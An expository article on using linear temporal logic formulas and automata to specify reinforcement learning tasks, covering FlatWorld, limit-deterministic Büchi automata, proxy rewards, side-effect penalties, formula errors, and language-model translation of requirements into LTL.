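# Linear temporal logic rewards in reinforcement learning, and how optimising them can neglect the task reward

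## Temporal logic, automata and the two rewards

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for statements about sequences of states. A designer can use it to require that something happen eventually, hold always, or keep happening forever. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying computer programs. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, later adopted it to specify what a trained agent should do.

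A requirement such as "visit these three regions over and over and never enter that one" can be written as a short formula in linear temporal logic (LTL). The formula is either true or false of an entire infinite run, but learning algorithms need numerical rewards. Researchers therefore translate the formula into an automaton, which tracks progress on it, and give the agent a reward when the automaton reaches certain states. This LTL proxy reward is not equivalent to the formula. Many tasks also have an ordinary reward for things like saving energy or moving smoothly, called the task reward here (papers call it the MDP reward or, with the sign reversed, the cost). Training on both together can fail in two ways. The agent may increase the proxy reward without regard to the task reward, or it may collect the task reward and ignore the formula. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle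 Experience Replay* (Shah, Voloshin and colleagues, 2024) discusses both failures and includes a toy environment, FlatWorld, that is simple enough to illustrate all the definitions.

### FlatWorld as a decision process

FlatWorld is a plane with coloured regions. The agent, a dot, starts at (−1, −1), and each action moves it at most 0.1 units along each axis. (The paper gives the range of each action coordinate as 0 to 1, which would only let the agent move up and to the right. The trained agents travel in circles, so the intended range is presumably −1 to 1.) The temporal logic formula requires the agent to keep visiting the red, green and yellow regions forever and never enter the blue one. Visiting red, green or yellow gives no task reward. The task reward comes from small purple regions, which are not part of the formula and give 1 per visit. Their positions are random but fixed for each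 training run. Shah and colleagues chose environments of this kind to distinguish an agent that has learned the formula from one that has only learned to collect reward.

The standard mathematical model of such a situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has the following parts:

- A set of states. In FlatWorld a state is a position in the plane.
- A set of actions. In FlatWorld an action is a small shift.
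- A transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once the current state and action are known. In FlatWorld there is no chance involved: the new position is the old one plus the shift.
- A distribution over starting states, here the single point (−1, −1).
- A reward function r(s, a), here 1 for a visit to purple and 0 otherwise.
- A discount factor γ between 0 and 1, by which a reward t steps ahead counts only γᵗ as much as a reward now. With γ = 0.98, the value in the FlatWorld experiments, a purple region that the agent reaches after 50 steps contributes about 0.36.

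"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent does not know the transition function and has to learn from experience. It learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, part of a policy could be "at the starting point, move right with probability 0.9 and up with probability 0.1".

A labelling function L connects the MDP to the logic. The designer picks a few atomic propositions, basic statements that are true or false in any given state. FlatWorld has four, r, g, b and y, for being in the red, green, blue or yellow region. L returns the set of propositions true in a state, so a point inside red has the label {r} and open ground has the empty label. Four propositions allow 16 different labels. An infinite run of the agent produces an infinite sequence of labels, and the truth of the formula depends only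 on that sequence. Two runs with the same sequence of labels therefore satisfy the same formulas, even if one collected more purple than the other.

### The operators of LTL

*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) uses the usual minimal syntax, in which formulas combine atomic propositions using "not" (¬), "and" (&) and two temporal operators, next (X) and until (U). Other operators are abbreviations. For example, "eventually φ" means "true until φ", and "always φ" means "not eventually not φ". A formula is true or false at a given step of an infinite sequence, and a run satisfies the formula if the formula is true at step 0.

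| Operator | True at a step when | Example in FlatWorld |
|---|---|---|
| X φ (next) | φ is true one step later | X r: the agent is in red at the next step |
| F φ (eventually) | φ is true now or at some later step | F g: the agent reaches green |
| G φ (always) | φ is true now and at every later step | G ¬b: the agent never enters blue |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ is true now or later, and φ is true at every step before that | ¬g U r: the agent reaches red, and does not enter green before it does |

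The operators nest, and their order changes the meaning. GF y means that at every moment a visit to yellow still lies ahead, so the agent visits yellow infinitely often. FG y means that from some moment on the agent stays in yellow forever.

The FlatWorld assignment, in full, is

G(F r & F g & F y) & G(¬b).

The formula requires the agent to visit red, green and yellow infinitely often and never be in blue. It sets no deadline between visits, so an agent can spend a million steps elsewhere before returning to green and still satisfy the formula.

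The formula doesn't impose an order either. Shah and colleagues give F(y) & X(F(r)) as an example of ordered progress, "yellow, then red", but a run that reaches red at step 3 and yellow at step 10 also satisfies it, because each half is true on its own. The nested formula F(y & X F r) enforces the order by requiring a visit to red after a visit to yellow. Under an outer "always", however, even nesting can have no effect. For its experiments, the same paper lists a version of the FlatWorld formula with green inside a "next" after red and yellow inside a further "next" after green. This is logically equivalent to the version above, although it looks like a sequence, because if every region recurs forever, a future visit to each is always guaranteed, even when counting starts one or two steps later.

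LTL cannot express every condition on an infinite run. For example, no LTL formula expresses "the agent is in red at every even-numbered step, and the odd-numbered steps do not matter", although a finite automaton can check it easily. Conditions that a finite automaton can check on infinite runs are called omega-regular objectives, and LTL formulas express a subset of them. Most of what follows about automata applies to all omega-regular objectives.

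### An automaton for the FlatWorld formula

We can build the automaton by hand by making it wait for one colour at a time. It reads the label of each state the agent enters and moves as follows.

| Automaton state | Meaning | Next state, if the label does not contain blue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (initial) | waiting for red | 2 on red, otherwise stay at 1 |
| 2 | waiting for green | 3 on green, otherwise stay at 2 |
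| 3 | waiting for yellow | 0 on yellow, otherwise stay at 3 |
| 0 (accepting) | a round is complete | 2 on red, otherwise 1 |
| failure | the agent has entered blue | failure, whatever the label |

A label that contains blue leads from any state to failure, and no edge leads out of failure. A complete automaton also needs shortcuts for labels with several colours. For example, a point in both red and green would take it from state 1 straight to state 3. With these shortcuts it has five states and 18 edges, the same counts that Shah and colleagues report for the automaton they generated with software. In their FlatWorld the yellow and green regions do not overlap, so some of the shortcuts can never be used.

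An automaton that reads infinite input has no last state to inspect, so it needs another rule for acceptance. Under Büchi acceptance, the rule used here, the automaton accepts a run that visits an accepting state infinitely often, so one visit to state 0 means only that the agent has finished one round.

This rule matches the formula exactly, even though the machine waits for the colours in a fixed order and the formula doesn't specify an order. Suppose the agent avoids blue and visits each of the three colours infinitely often. Then the colour the machine is waiting for always comes, so the machine never gets stuck and returns to 0 infinitely often. Conversely, the machine must read a red, a green and a yellow between two returns to 0, so infinitely many returns imply infinitely many visits to each colour.

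The fixed order does affect how often the machine accepts. An agent that circles red, green, yellow reaches the accepting state, state 0, once per lap. An agent that circles red, yellow, green reaches it only once every two laps. After the first red, the machine can advance only on green, so the first yellow has no effect. After green it can advance only on yellow, so the next red has no effect either. Both agents satisfy the formula, but the first receives more reward per lap if the reward is given for each visit to the accepting state.

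Büchi acceptance also means that a single step into blue permanently violates the formula, but no finite period of good behaviour can establish that the run satisfies it, since the agent might later stop visiting green.

### Why some formulas need jumps

The machine above is deterministic, meaning each label leads to exactly one next state. No deterministic Büchi automaton exists for FG y, which means "eventually stay in yellow forever".

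Suppose a deterministic Büchi automaton accepted exactly the runs that satisfy FG y. It would accept the all-yellow run, so it must reach an accepting state after finitely many yellow steps. If the next step is outside yellow and all later steps are yellow, the run still satisfies FG y, so the automaton must reach an accepting state again. Another step outside yellow can then follow, and repeating this forever produces a run that leaves yellow infinitely often and therefore violates FG y. On this run the automaton passes through accepting states infinitely often. Since it has only finitely many states, at least one accepting state recurs forever, so the automaton accepts a run that it should reject.

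The solution is to let something other than the labels decide when the final stay in yellow has begun. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023) describe such a machine in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, for an earlier version of FlatWorld with three zones. The machine starts in state 0 and can stay there as long as the agent likes, whatever the labels. From there it can jump to state 1, which is accepting. It stays in state 1 as long as each label includes yellow, and the first label without yellow sends it to state 2, a sink it never leaves.

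A jump is an extra action that reads no label and does not move the agent in the plane. In effect, it commits the agent to having reached yellow for good. If the agent jumps too early and then has to step outside yellow even once, it fails the task. Jumping late does not reduce satisfaction, but an agent that never jumps never reaches the accepting state. Hasanbeig and colleagues describe jumps as guesses and discard a run whose guess turns out wrong.

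An automaton of this type is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA). Its states are divided into an initial part and a deterministic part. The deterministic part contains all the accepting states, every label there leads to exactly one next state, and no transition leaves it. There can be a choice of next state only in the initial part, and the jumps lead from there into the deterministic part. The hand-built automaton for the FlatWorld formula is an LDBA without jumps.

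Every LTL formula has an equivalent LDBA. Sickert, Esparza and colleagues, in *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*, construct it directly from the formula. The initial part guesses which of the formula's "always" subformulas will eventually become true, and the deterministic part verifies that guess. Earlier work used deterministic Rabin automata, which avoid guessing but need a more complicated acceptance rule. According to Hasanbeig and colleagues, the size of a Rabin automaton can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. They prefer the LDBA because its size is only exponential for a large fragment of LTL and because its simpler acceptance rule makes rewards easier to define.

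Sickert and Křetínský point out in *MoChiBA*, however, that only a special subclass of LDBAs can replace Rabin automata for computing probabilities in an MDP. This is because an agent has to jump without knowing how future chance events will turn out. For example, the formula "the next toss is heads or the next toss is not heads" is true of every run. Suppose a badly chosen LDBA for this formula must jump at the start into either a heads branch or a tails branch. It describes the runs correctly, since for every run one of the two jumps leads to acceptance. But an agent facing a fair coin will pick the right branch only half the time, so the computed probability of satisfying the formula is one half instead of one.

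### The product of environment and automaton

A policy that sees only the agent's position cannot complete the FlatWorld task efficiently, because the best direction from a given point depends on which region comes next. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints*, give the example of a robot that must walk back and forth forever between an office and a coffee room. In the corridor between them, the robot's position alone does not determine which way it should go. The automaton state provides the missing memory by tracking which destination comes next.

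The product MDP combines the two. Its states are pairs (s, b), where s is the state of the environment and b the state of the automaton, and its actions are those of the environment plus any jumps available in b. The probability of moving from (s, b) to (s′, b′) under action a is:

- P(s, a, s′), if a is an ordinary action and b′ is the state that the automaton reaches from b when it reads L(s′), the label of the new state;
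- 1, if a is a jump from b to b′ and s′ = s;
- 0 in all other cases.

The table below follows the agent through the product. Steps 0 to 3 use the short example from Shah and colleagues, in which the agent starts on open ground, reaches red, crosses open ground and reaches green. The automaton path is 1, 2, 2, 3. The later steps extend the example for illustration. Each row represents one leg of the journey, which would take several environment steps in FlatWorld.

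| Step | Where the agent is | Label | Automaton state | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | starting point | { } | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | red region | {r} | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | open ground | { } | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | green region | {g} | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | purple region | { } | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | yellow region | {y} | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | open ground | { } | 1 | 0 |

At step 4 the agent earns task reward but the automaton stays in the same state, because purple has no proposition and so has the same label as open ground. At step 5 the automaton changes state but the agent earns no task reward. If the agent had crossed blue on its way to yellow, the automaton would have entered the failure state and stayed there, but every purple region would still have given a task reward of 1.

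An implementation doesn't have to construct the product in memory. Hasanbeig and colleagues note that storing the current automaton state and updating it from each new label is enough. The policy then needs no additional memory over pairs (s, b), and in the original environment it is a policy with a small finite memory.

### Where an agent can satisfy the formula forever

Acceptance depends on what happens infinitely often, so it helps to know where in the product an agent can stay forever. An end component, as usually defined for finitely many states, is a set of states together with a set of permitted actions for each state. No permitted action can lead outside the set, and the permitted actions must be enough to get from any state in the set to any other. The end component is accepting if it contains at least one product state whose automaton part is accepting. An agent inside an accepting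 end component can stay there forever and visit that state infinitely often.

If FlatWorld is a finite grid in which the agent can reach each of the three colours without crossing blue, the product states it can reach without entering blue form an accepting end component, where the permitted actions are those that carry no risk of entering blue. The product states with the automaton in "failure" also contain end components, but these are rejecting. If wind could sometimes blow the agent sideways, a step along the edge of blue would no longer be permitted, however small the probability. Voloshin and colleagues exclude such an action in their own example because it might trap the agent in a rejecting component, and the agent would face that risk every time it took the action.

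In a finite MDP, the highest achievable probability of satisfying the formula equals the highest achievable probability of reaching an accepting end component. This reduces a question about infinite runs to one about reaching certain states, and Hasanbeig and colleagues rely on it in their main proof. A good policy therefore has two phases. It first reaches an accepting component with as little risk as possible, then stays there and keeps revisiting the accepting state.

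The second phase requires very little of the agent. Inside a finite accepting end component, an agent that picks permitted actions at random will visit every state, including the accepting one, infinitely often with probability 1. On the grid version of FlatWorld, a random walk that avoids any action that could lead into blue is therefore as certain to satisfy the formula as the most efficient circuit. Many policies satisfy the formula equally well, so the task reward is needed to rank them.

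Minimising cost can also lead an agent away from accepting states. Voloshin and colleagues describe an accepting component in which moves between two ordinary states cost 4 each, while the detour through the accepting state includes moves that cost 7. An agent that chooses uniformly among the permitted actions satisfies the formula with probability 1 at an average cost of about 5. An agent that moves only between the two ordinary states reduces the average cost to 4, but it never visits the accepting state again, so the probability of satisfaction drops to 0. If that agent takes the detour with some tiny probability at each opportunity, the probability of satisfaction returns to 1, and the average cost can be kept as close to 4 as desired by making the detour rare enough.

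### Two quantities to compare, and two senses of "side effect"

For any policy π there are now two numbers to look at. The satisfaction probability, P[π ⊨ φ], is the probability that a run produced by π satisfies the formula φ. (Some papers also call a policy "satisfying" outright. Hasanbeig and colleagues do so whenever this probability is above zero, which is a much weaker claim than it sounds.) The expected task reward is

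R(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

the average, over runs produced by π, of the discounted sum of task rewards. A policy is probability-optimal if no other policy has a higher satisfaction probability. Shah and colleagues state the goal of training as finding, among the probability-optimal policies, one with the highest expected task reward. No amount of purple can make up for a lower chance of satisfying the formula.

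With a discount factor of 0.98, more than 90% of the total weight in R(π) falls on the first 120 steps, which is also the length of a training run in FlatWorld. The satisfaction probability barely depends on those steps, because an agent that stays out of blue and does not cut itself off from the other colours can do anything else for 120 steps and still satisfy the formula afterwards.

Three FlatWorld policies show how satisfaction probability and task reward can differ. An agent that circles the coloured regions and ignores purple has a satisfaction probability of 1 but collects task reward only by accident. A second agent that makes the same circuit with detours to nearby purple regions also has a satisfaction probability of 1 and earns more task reward. A third that finds a cluster of purple regions and never leaves it may earn the most task reward, but its satisfaction probability is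 0. Under the stated goal, the second agent is the best of the three. However, an algorithm never observes the satisfaction probability directly. It uses the LTL proxy reward instead, usually added to the task reward with some weight, and whether the second agent still ranks first depends on the proxy and the weight.

The term "side effect" has two meanings in this setting. From here on, it means a change in the task reward caused by the agent optimising the proxy for the formula. Suppose further training makes the FlatWorld agent's circuits slightly faster, which raises the proxy, and the new route happens to bypass all the purple regions. The resulting fall in task reward is a side effect, as a rise would have been if the faster route had led through purple. Shah and colleagues have this kind of change in mind when they warn that, under certain conditions, optimisation will keep improving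 the proxy regardless of what happens to the task reward. Side effects in this sense can at least be measured, because the task reward is available.

Much of the AI safety literature uses the same words for a change in the world that no objective covers. Suppose the FlatWorld agent is a wheeled robot on a lawn, and its endless circuit wears a rut into the grass. None of the four propositions refers to the grass, and neither does the reward for purple. The satisfaction probability and the expected task reward could both be at their maximum while the lawn is ruined, and nothing in the training data would show the damage. A designer who cares about the lawn has to include it in one of the two objectives, as a proposition in the formula or as a term in the task reward.

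## Deciding what goes in the formula and what goes in the task reward

Because the task reward only ranks the probability-optimal policies, anything in the formula takes absolute priority over it. Required behaviour therefore belongs in the formula, and preferences among acceptable behaviours belong in the task reward. For each behaviour, a designer can ask whether a large enough gain elsewhere would ever justify giving it up. For example, avoiding blue belongs in the formula because no number of purple regions justifies entering blue, while visiting purple belongs in the task reward because an extra purple region may well justify a slightly longer circuit.

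### What a single cost function loses

The alternative is to express everything as one number. Voloshin and colleagues argue that this erases the distinction between what is required and what is desirable. Suppose the agent receives a penalty of 10 for entering blue and a reward of 1 for each purple region it visits. Ignoring discounting, a shortcut through blue increases the total reward if it leads to at least eleven more purple regions. Raising the penalty to 1,000 only raises that threshold to 1,001.

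Their Safe Delivery example shows that the values assigned to outcomes may even have to be in the reverse of the intuitive order. One computer has to send a packet to another without interference, and the agent can choose between two policies. Under policy 1, a hacker reads every packet and passes it on, so the packet always arrives but never safely. Under policy 2, a hacker steals the packet with probability p and otherwise leaves it alone. Only policy 2 can deliver the packet safely, so the designer wants the agent to choose it.

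Let the cost function charge R per step once the packet has arrived and S per step once the hacker has stolen it. The long-run average costs of the two policies are

g₁ = R and g₂ = pS + (1 − p)R.

The difference g₂ − g₁ is p(S − R), so policy 2 has the lower penalty only if R is greater than S, which means the designer must penalise receiving a packet more than having it stolen. With the more natural values R = 1 and S = 10, and with p = 0.1, the penalty is 1 for policy 1 and 1.9 for policy 2, so the agent chooses policy 1 and sends every packet past the hacker, who reads it. The formula G s, where s means that the current state is safe, gives the intended ranking without numerical penalties, because policy 1 satisfies it with probability 0 and policy 2 with probability 1 − p.

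The example slightly overstates the weakness of cost functions. The cost function fails because "received" is the same state whether or not someone has read the packet. If the state recorded this, the designer could assign a separate cost U to receiving a packet that has been read, and policy 2 would win whenever U exceeds pS + (1 − p)R. The automaton for G s supplies this memory, because it stays in its failure state after the first unsafe step. But the threshold for U still depends on p. It is 1.9 in the case above, and 5.5 if p is 0.5. With the formula, the designer doesn't need to know p.

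Voloshin and colleagues in fact put the whole task into the formula, including the merely desirable parts, and leave only things like time and energy to the cost function. This can backfire, because everything in a formula is mandatory. Suppose a designer adds "visit purple infinitely often" to the FlatWorld formula, and every visit to purple carries at least a 1% risk that wind blows the agent into blue. An agent that keeps visiting purple will then enter blue sooner or later with probability 1. No policy can satisfy the formula with a probability above 0, so every policy is probability-optimal, including one that drives straight into blue. (Less extreme formulas can still hide a trade-off between safety and progress inside a single satisfaction probability, which matters when choosing how to combine the two objectives.)

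### Errors in the formula

A formula can be grammatical and still describe the wrong task. The table gives three examples for a wheeled robot that does the FlatWorld rounds. The symbol → means "implies".

| Error | Faulty formula | How the robot can satisfy it | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gameable label | GF r, where r is true when the camera image is mostly red | It parks in front of a red sign | GF (r & m), where m is true when the position sensor places the robot inside the red region |
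| Condition that never arises | G(r → F g) | It never enters red | G(r → F g) & GF r |
| Missing requirement | G(F r & F g & F y) | It drives through blue | G(F r & F g & F y) & G(¬b) |

The first error lies in the labelling function. *Teaching Multiple Tasks to an RL Agent using LTL* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) describes this function as a set of detectors for events and properties, comparable to object detectors in computer vision. The automaton reads only the detectors' output, so the robot makes progress wherever the red detector fires, even outside the red region. If the position sensor is reliable by itself, the designer can redefine r without changing the formula.

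The second error comes from implication, which is true whenever its condition is false, so an agent can satisfy "whenever in red, later reach green" by staying out of red. It has a reason to learn this if green is hard to reach. A missing "always" has a similar effect. Voloshin and colleagues list a → F b as the basic pattern for a response, but without an outer G to apply it at every step, the formula covers only step 0, and any run that starts outside a satisfies it.

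Both this error and the omission of requirements turn up in practice. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, asked language models to formalise requirements from real software documents. One requirement permits manual override except under two conditions, called EMCON and HERO. A typical draft was

G((a & ¬e & ¬h) → X p),

where a means that an automatic control mode is active, e and h stand for the two conditions, and p means that override is permitted. If e or h is true, the left side is false and the implication holds whatever the value of p. The draft therefore never forbids an override. Adding G((a & (e or h)) → X ¬p) would repair it.

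Under another requirement, the user who started a call can talk and the others can only listen. Many drafts covered only one of these two conditions. If t means that the caller's microphone is open and o means that someone else's is, the draft G t leaves o unrestricted, while G(t & ¬o) covers both conditions. An omission like this is hard to notice during training because the agent can still satisfy the formula it was given with probability 1.

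A simple way to check a formula is to test it on example runs. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark in which each formula comes with one run that should satisfy it and one that should violate it. A designer can write such runs by hand. A run that never enters red and a run that crosses blue would expose the second and third errors in the table. They would not expose the first, because a designer who writes a run as a list of labels assumes the labels are correct.

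### Effects that neither objective mentions

Neither the formula nor the task reward would account for damage to a flower bed on the robot's route, just as neither accounts for the rut in the lawn. If crossing the bed saves even one step and speed is rewarded at all, the best policy crosses it on every lap. The designer has three kinds of remedy, which require different amounts of foresight.

The designer can add a "never" clause, G(¬f), where f means the robot is in the flower bed. The clause has the same priority as the rest of the formula, but it only covers damage the designer thought of and can detect. A "never" clause is also too rigid to serve as a general rule against damage. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare a robot that breaks a vase on its way across a room with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette.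 A blanket ban on irreversible changes would save the vase but also forbid the omelette, however high the reward for making it.

The designer can instead subtract a penalty λc from the task reward, where c is a cost for each violation and λ sets the penalty's size. In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) use a finite automaton to detect violations, so the penalty can depend on a pattern of behaviour such as moving left, right, left, right. They warn that a penalty large enough to make violations rare can make the agent overly cautious early in training, which slows exploration.

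In Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, they trained agents with a penalty that adjusts itself to keep violations under a limit. In nine of the twelve tasks, agents that could observe the state of the constraint automaton committed fewer violations than agents that could not. But in three of the twelve tasks, both kinds of agent earned about 3% or less of the reward that an unconstrained agent earned.

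Quint and colleagues also tried blocking. Before each action, the program checks whether the action would move the automaton to a violating state, and if so, substitutes the agent's next-best action. This guarantees no violations only if a safe action is always available.

**A general side-effect penalty.** This remedy is meant for damage that the designer did not foresee. Krakovna and colleagues replace the reward at each step with

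r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁),

where s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The choice of baseline matters a great deal:

- If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to prevent changes that are none of its business. In a simulated sushi restaurant, it took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it.
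- If the baseline is the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing from the start, the agent may undo its own work. An agent that received a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt put the vase back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without its intervention.
- If the baseline is the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing at the last step only, neither incentive arises.

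The choice of the measure d matters too. A simple one measures how hard it is to return to the baseline. Any irreversible act makes returning impossible, so breaking a hundred vases is penalised no more than breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues instead propose relative reachability, which is the average, over all states, of how much harder each state has become to reach.

Take a room with n vases, each intact or broken, and count a state as reachable if the agent can get there in any number of steps. Each broken vase halves the number of reachable states, so breaking one vase gives a deviation of 1/2, two give 3/4 and three give 7/8. Each further vase adds half as much as the last, so breaking a hundred gives less than twice the deviation of breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest, as future work, weighting some states more than others, which might help with this.

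In their three main test environments, relative reachability with the last-step baseline avoided the bad behaviour every time, as did attainable utility, a related measure that tracks changes in the agent's ability to earn other possible rewards. These are best-case results, because the researchers chose β separately for each environment using a hidden score that reflected what the designer really wanted. A designer who has not thought of the flower bed has no such score to tune against. The exact method also compares all pairs of states, which is feasible only in very small worlds. Doing nothing can also be a harmful baseline. A car on a winding road would crash if the agent did nothing, so a penalty measured against that crash would ignore coffee spilled in the car.

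These measures also consider only what the agent itself could still do. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) instead adds the rewards of others, multiplied by a "caring coefficient" α. In one experiment, two agents need the same key to make a box. With α = 0, the first agent leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second cannot finish and scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by 1 and raises the second's by 90, so the first returns it when α exceeds 1/90, and the scores become −25 and −33. When α exceeds 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first, which swaps the two scores without improving the total.

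Some of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' other formulas count the effect on others only when the agent finishes its task. Those would not work for FlatWorld, where the task never ends, but the formula in the key experiment would, because it applies at every step. It requires knowing, at least roughly, what the others want, and the researchers leave open how to find that out.

All of these penalties go into the task reward, so they can only rank policies that already maximise the probability of satisfying the formula. If crossing the flower bed raised that probability from 0.98 to 0.99, the best policy under the stated goal would cross it however large the penalty. A designer who finds that unacceptable needs to include the "never" clause in the formula.

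### When another formalism fits better

LTL suits tasks that go on forever, but many tasks end, and "never enter blue" cannot be confirmed after finitely many steps. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore use co-safe LTL, the part of LTL whose formulas can be confirmed in finite time. Instead of G(¬b), they would write ¬b U h, "stay out of blue until reaching home", and the agent receives a reward of 1 when the formula becomes true. The formula doesn't constrain the agent after that, so the episode should end there. Another option is LTL over finite traces, which applies the same operators to runs that end, so that "never" means "not before the end".

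Signal temporal logic (STL) suits tasks with measured quantities and deadlines, such as "reach green within 10 seconds and stay at least half a metre from blue". In LTL, the designer would need a proposition for the distance and a chain of "next" operators for the deadline. STL also gives each run a robustness score, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and shows by how much. For the half-metre rule, a robot 0.7 metres from blue scores 0.2. Using these scores as rewards can also lead an agent to ignore the formula.

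If a task has stages with different rewards, a reward machine may be simpler. This is a finite-state machine that the designer writes directly, with a reward attached to each transition. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) point out that translating temporal logic into such machines typically produces large automata that are hard to interpret. They instead use short signal temporal logic formulas to detect events and reward machines to assign rewards for them. Their framework can run several machines at once and take a weighted sum of their rewards. If a designer puts a safety rule in one machine and a preference in another, this sum combines them into a single scalar again, with the problem that Voloshin and colleagues describe.

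### Refining and drafting formulas automatically

A formula can also be correct but too vague to learn from. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a program that repairs vague specifications after a failed training run. It works with SpectRL, a language for finite tasks such as "reach this region, then that one, while staying in safe states". AutoSpec finds the leg of the task where the agent fails and tries four repairs in order: shrinking the target or safe region, adding a waypoint, narrowing the region where the leg begins, and looking for another route.

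In one test, the goal region included a blocked room from which the agent could not escape. AutoSpec removed that room from the goal, which raised the success rate from 15% to 85%. Adding a waypoint on a long route raised success from 20% to 90%. In randomly generated environments with 100 rooms, success rose from about 20% to about 60%. Narrowing a starting region raised success from 40% to 80%, but this gain needs more caution because the agent presumably no longer has to succeed from the starting points that AutoSpec removed.

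AutoSpec needs some successful runs to learn from. When Ambadkar and colleagues paired it with a learning algorithm that spread its exploration thinly over the whole task, some legs had no successes and AutoSpec could not repair them. It also does not yet handle endless tasks like the FlatWorld patrol. Ambadkar and colleagues prove that any run that satisfies the refined specification also satisfies the original, but this guarantee does not cover requirements that the designer forgot to write down.

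Language models can write a first draft of the formula. Newcomb and Ochoa gave six models 15 requirements, five times each, and checked the 450 formulas by hand. About a quarter were wrong, and the share of correct formulas ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. The most common faults were missing logic (32 cases), badly formulated propositions (29) and formulas that could be true even when the requirement was violated (23). These faults closely match the errors in the table above.

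Accuracy varied widely between requirements. Every model got the simplest one right every time, but only 17% of the drafts for the override rule and 27% of those for the call rule were correct. Asking again did not help much, since four of the six models never produced a correct override formula in five attempts. With only 15 requirements, a single difficult one shifts the overall average by several points. Newer models have also replaced the strongest of those tested, so the percentages may become outdated sooner than the kinds of error.

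Matching propositions to actual states is harder than getting the logic right. English and colleagues tested the two steps separately. When the sentences already had placeholders for the propositions, the best system translated 100% of them correctly in all three of the benchmark's settings. Matching each phrase to the right condition in the environment was much less accurate. In the warehouse setting, where a system has to work out, for example, that "glass for alcoholic beverage" means the object `wine_glass`, the best method matched every phrase correctly in only 13% of sentences. On the full task, the best combination of methods scored between 46% and 60%. These scores may be too high, because they nearly equal the share of formulas that correctly classified one good and one bad example run, and a formula with a wrongly matched proposition can sometimes pass that check. The tests used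 GPT-3.5 and small versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so current models may do better.

More recent systems add checks around the language model. *LTLGuard* (2026) restricts a small model to valid syntax and gives it relevant examples, which improved the output of every model tested, especially those that were initially weak at temporal logic. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) adds a verification filter and a repair module. Its test set has 218,871 requirements from thirteen domains, each with its propositions already defined, so the test largely leaves out the matching step, where the systems in English and colleagues' benchmark did worst.

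## Turning the automaton into a reward signal

A run satisfies the formula if the automaton visits an accepting state infinitely often. The simplest LTL proxy reward therefore gives the agent 1 whenever the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise, discounted by the same factor γ at every step, as with the task reward. Any standard learning algorithm can maximise the discounted sum of these rewards. However, the sum depends on how soon and how frequently the agent reaches accepting states, neither of which affects whether the run satisfies the formula.

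### How ordinary discounting misleads

Suppose policy A enters an accepting loop immediately with probability 0.6 and otherwise falls into a trap, where it can never satisfy the formula. Policy B always reaches an accepting loop, but only after 20 steps. Every state in both loops is accepting. A satisfies the formula with probability 0.6 and B with probability 1, so B is the better policy.

An agent in such a loop receives 1 at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − γ) on arrival. The proxy values are therefore

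V(A) = 0.6 / (1 − γ) and V(B) = γ²⁰ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.95, A scores 12 and B about 7.2, so training selects the worse policy. With γ = 0.99, A scores 60 and B about 82, so training selects B. The ranking changes at γ ≈ 0.975, where γ²⁰ equals 0.6. That threshold depends on how many steps B needs, which the designer usually doesn't know. If B needed 200 steps, γ would have to be above 0.997.

It might seem that a discount factor very close to 1 would always be safe. In their paper on eventual discounting, Voloshin and colleagues give an example where it isn't. A safe policy always reaches an accepting state and then returns to it every second step. A risky policy reaches an accepting state with probability α and then stays there, but otherwise gets stuck. Their proxy values are 1/(1 − γ²) and α/(1 − γ), so the risky policy wins whenever α is greater than 1/(1 + γ). (The paper gives the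 condition as α > 1/2, which is only the limit as γ approaches 1.)

With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.95, the risky policy scores 12 and the safe one 10.3. Raising γ to 0.99 widens the gap to 60 against 50.3. The safe policy scores higher only if γ is below 2/3, but A would then beat B by an enormous margin. No single discount factor ranks the policies correctly in both examples.

The same thing can happen in FlatWorld, where the hand-built automaton accepts twice as often in one direction around the circuit as in the other. If wind made the red, green, yellow direction dangerous, an agent with γ close to 1 would still go that way to double its rate of reward, even with an almost 50% chance of ending up in blue.

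### Rewards from Rabin automata

Sadigh and colleagues proposed the first reward of this kind in 2014, before LDBAs became the usual choice. They used deterministic Rabin automata, which are defined with a list of pairs of sets. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits the first set only finitely often and the second infinitely often. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) summarises the scheme as a negative reward for visiting the first set of a pair and a positive reward for visiting the second.

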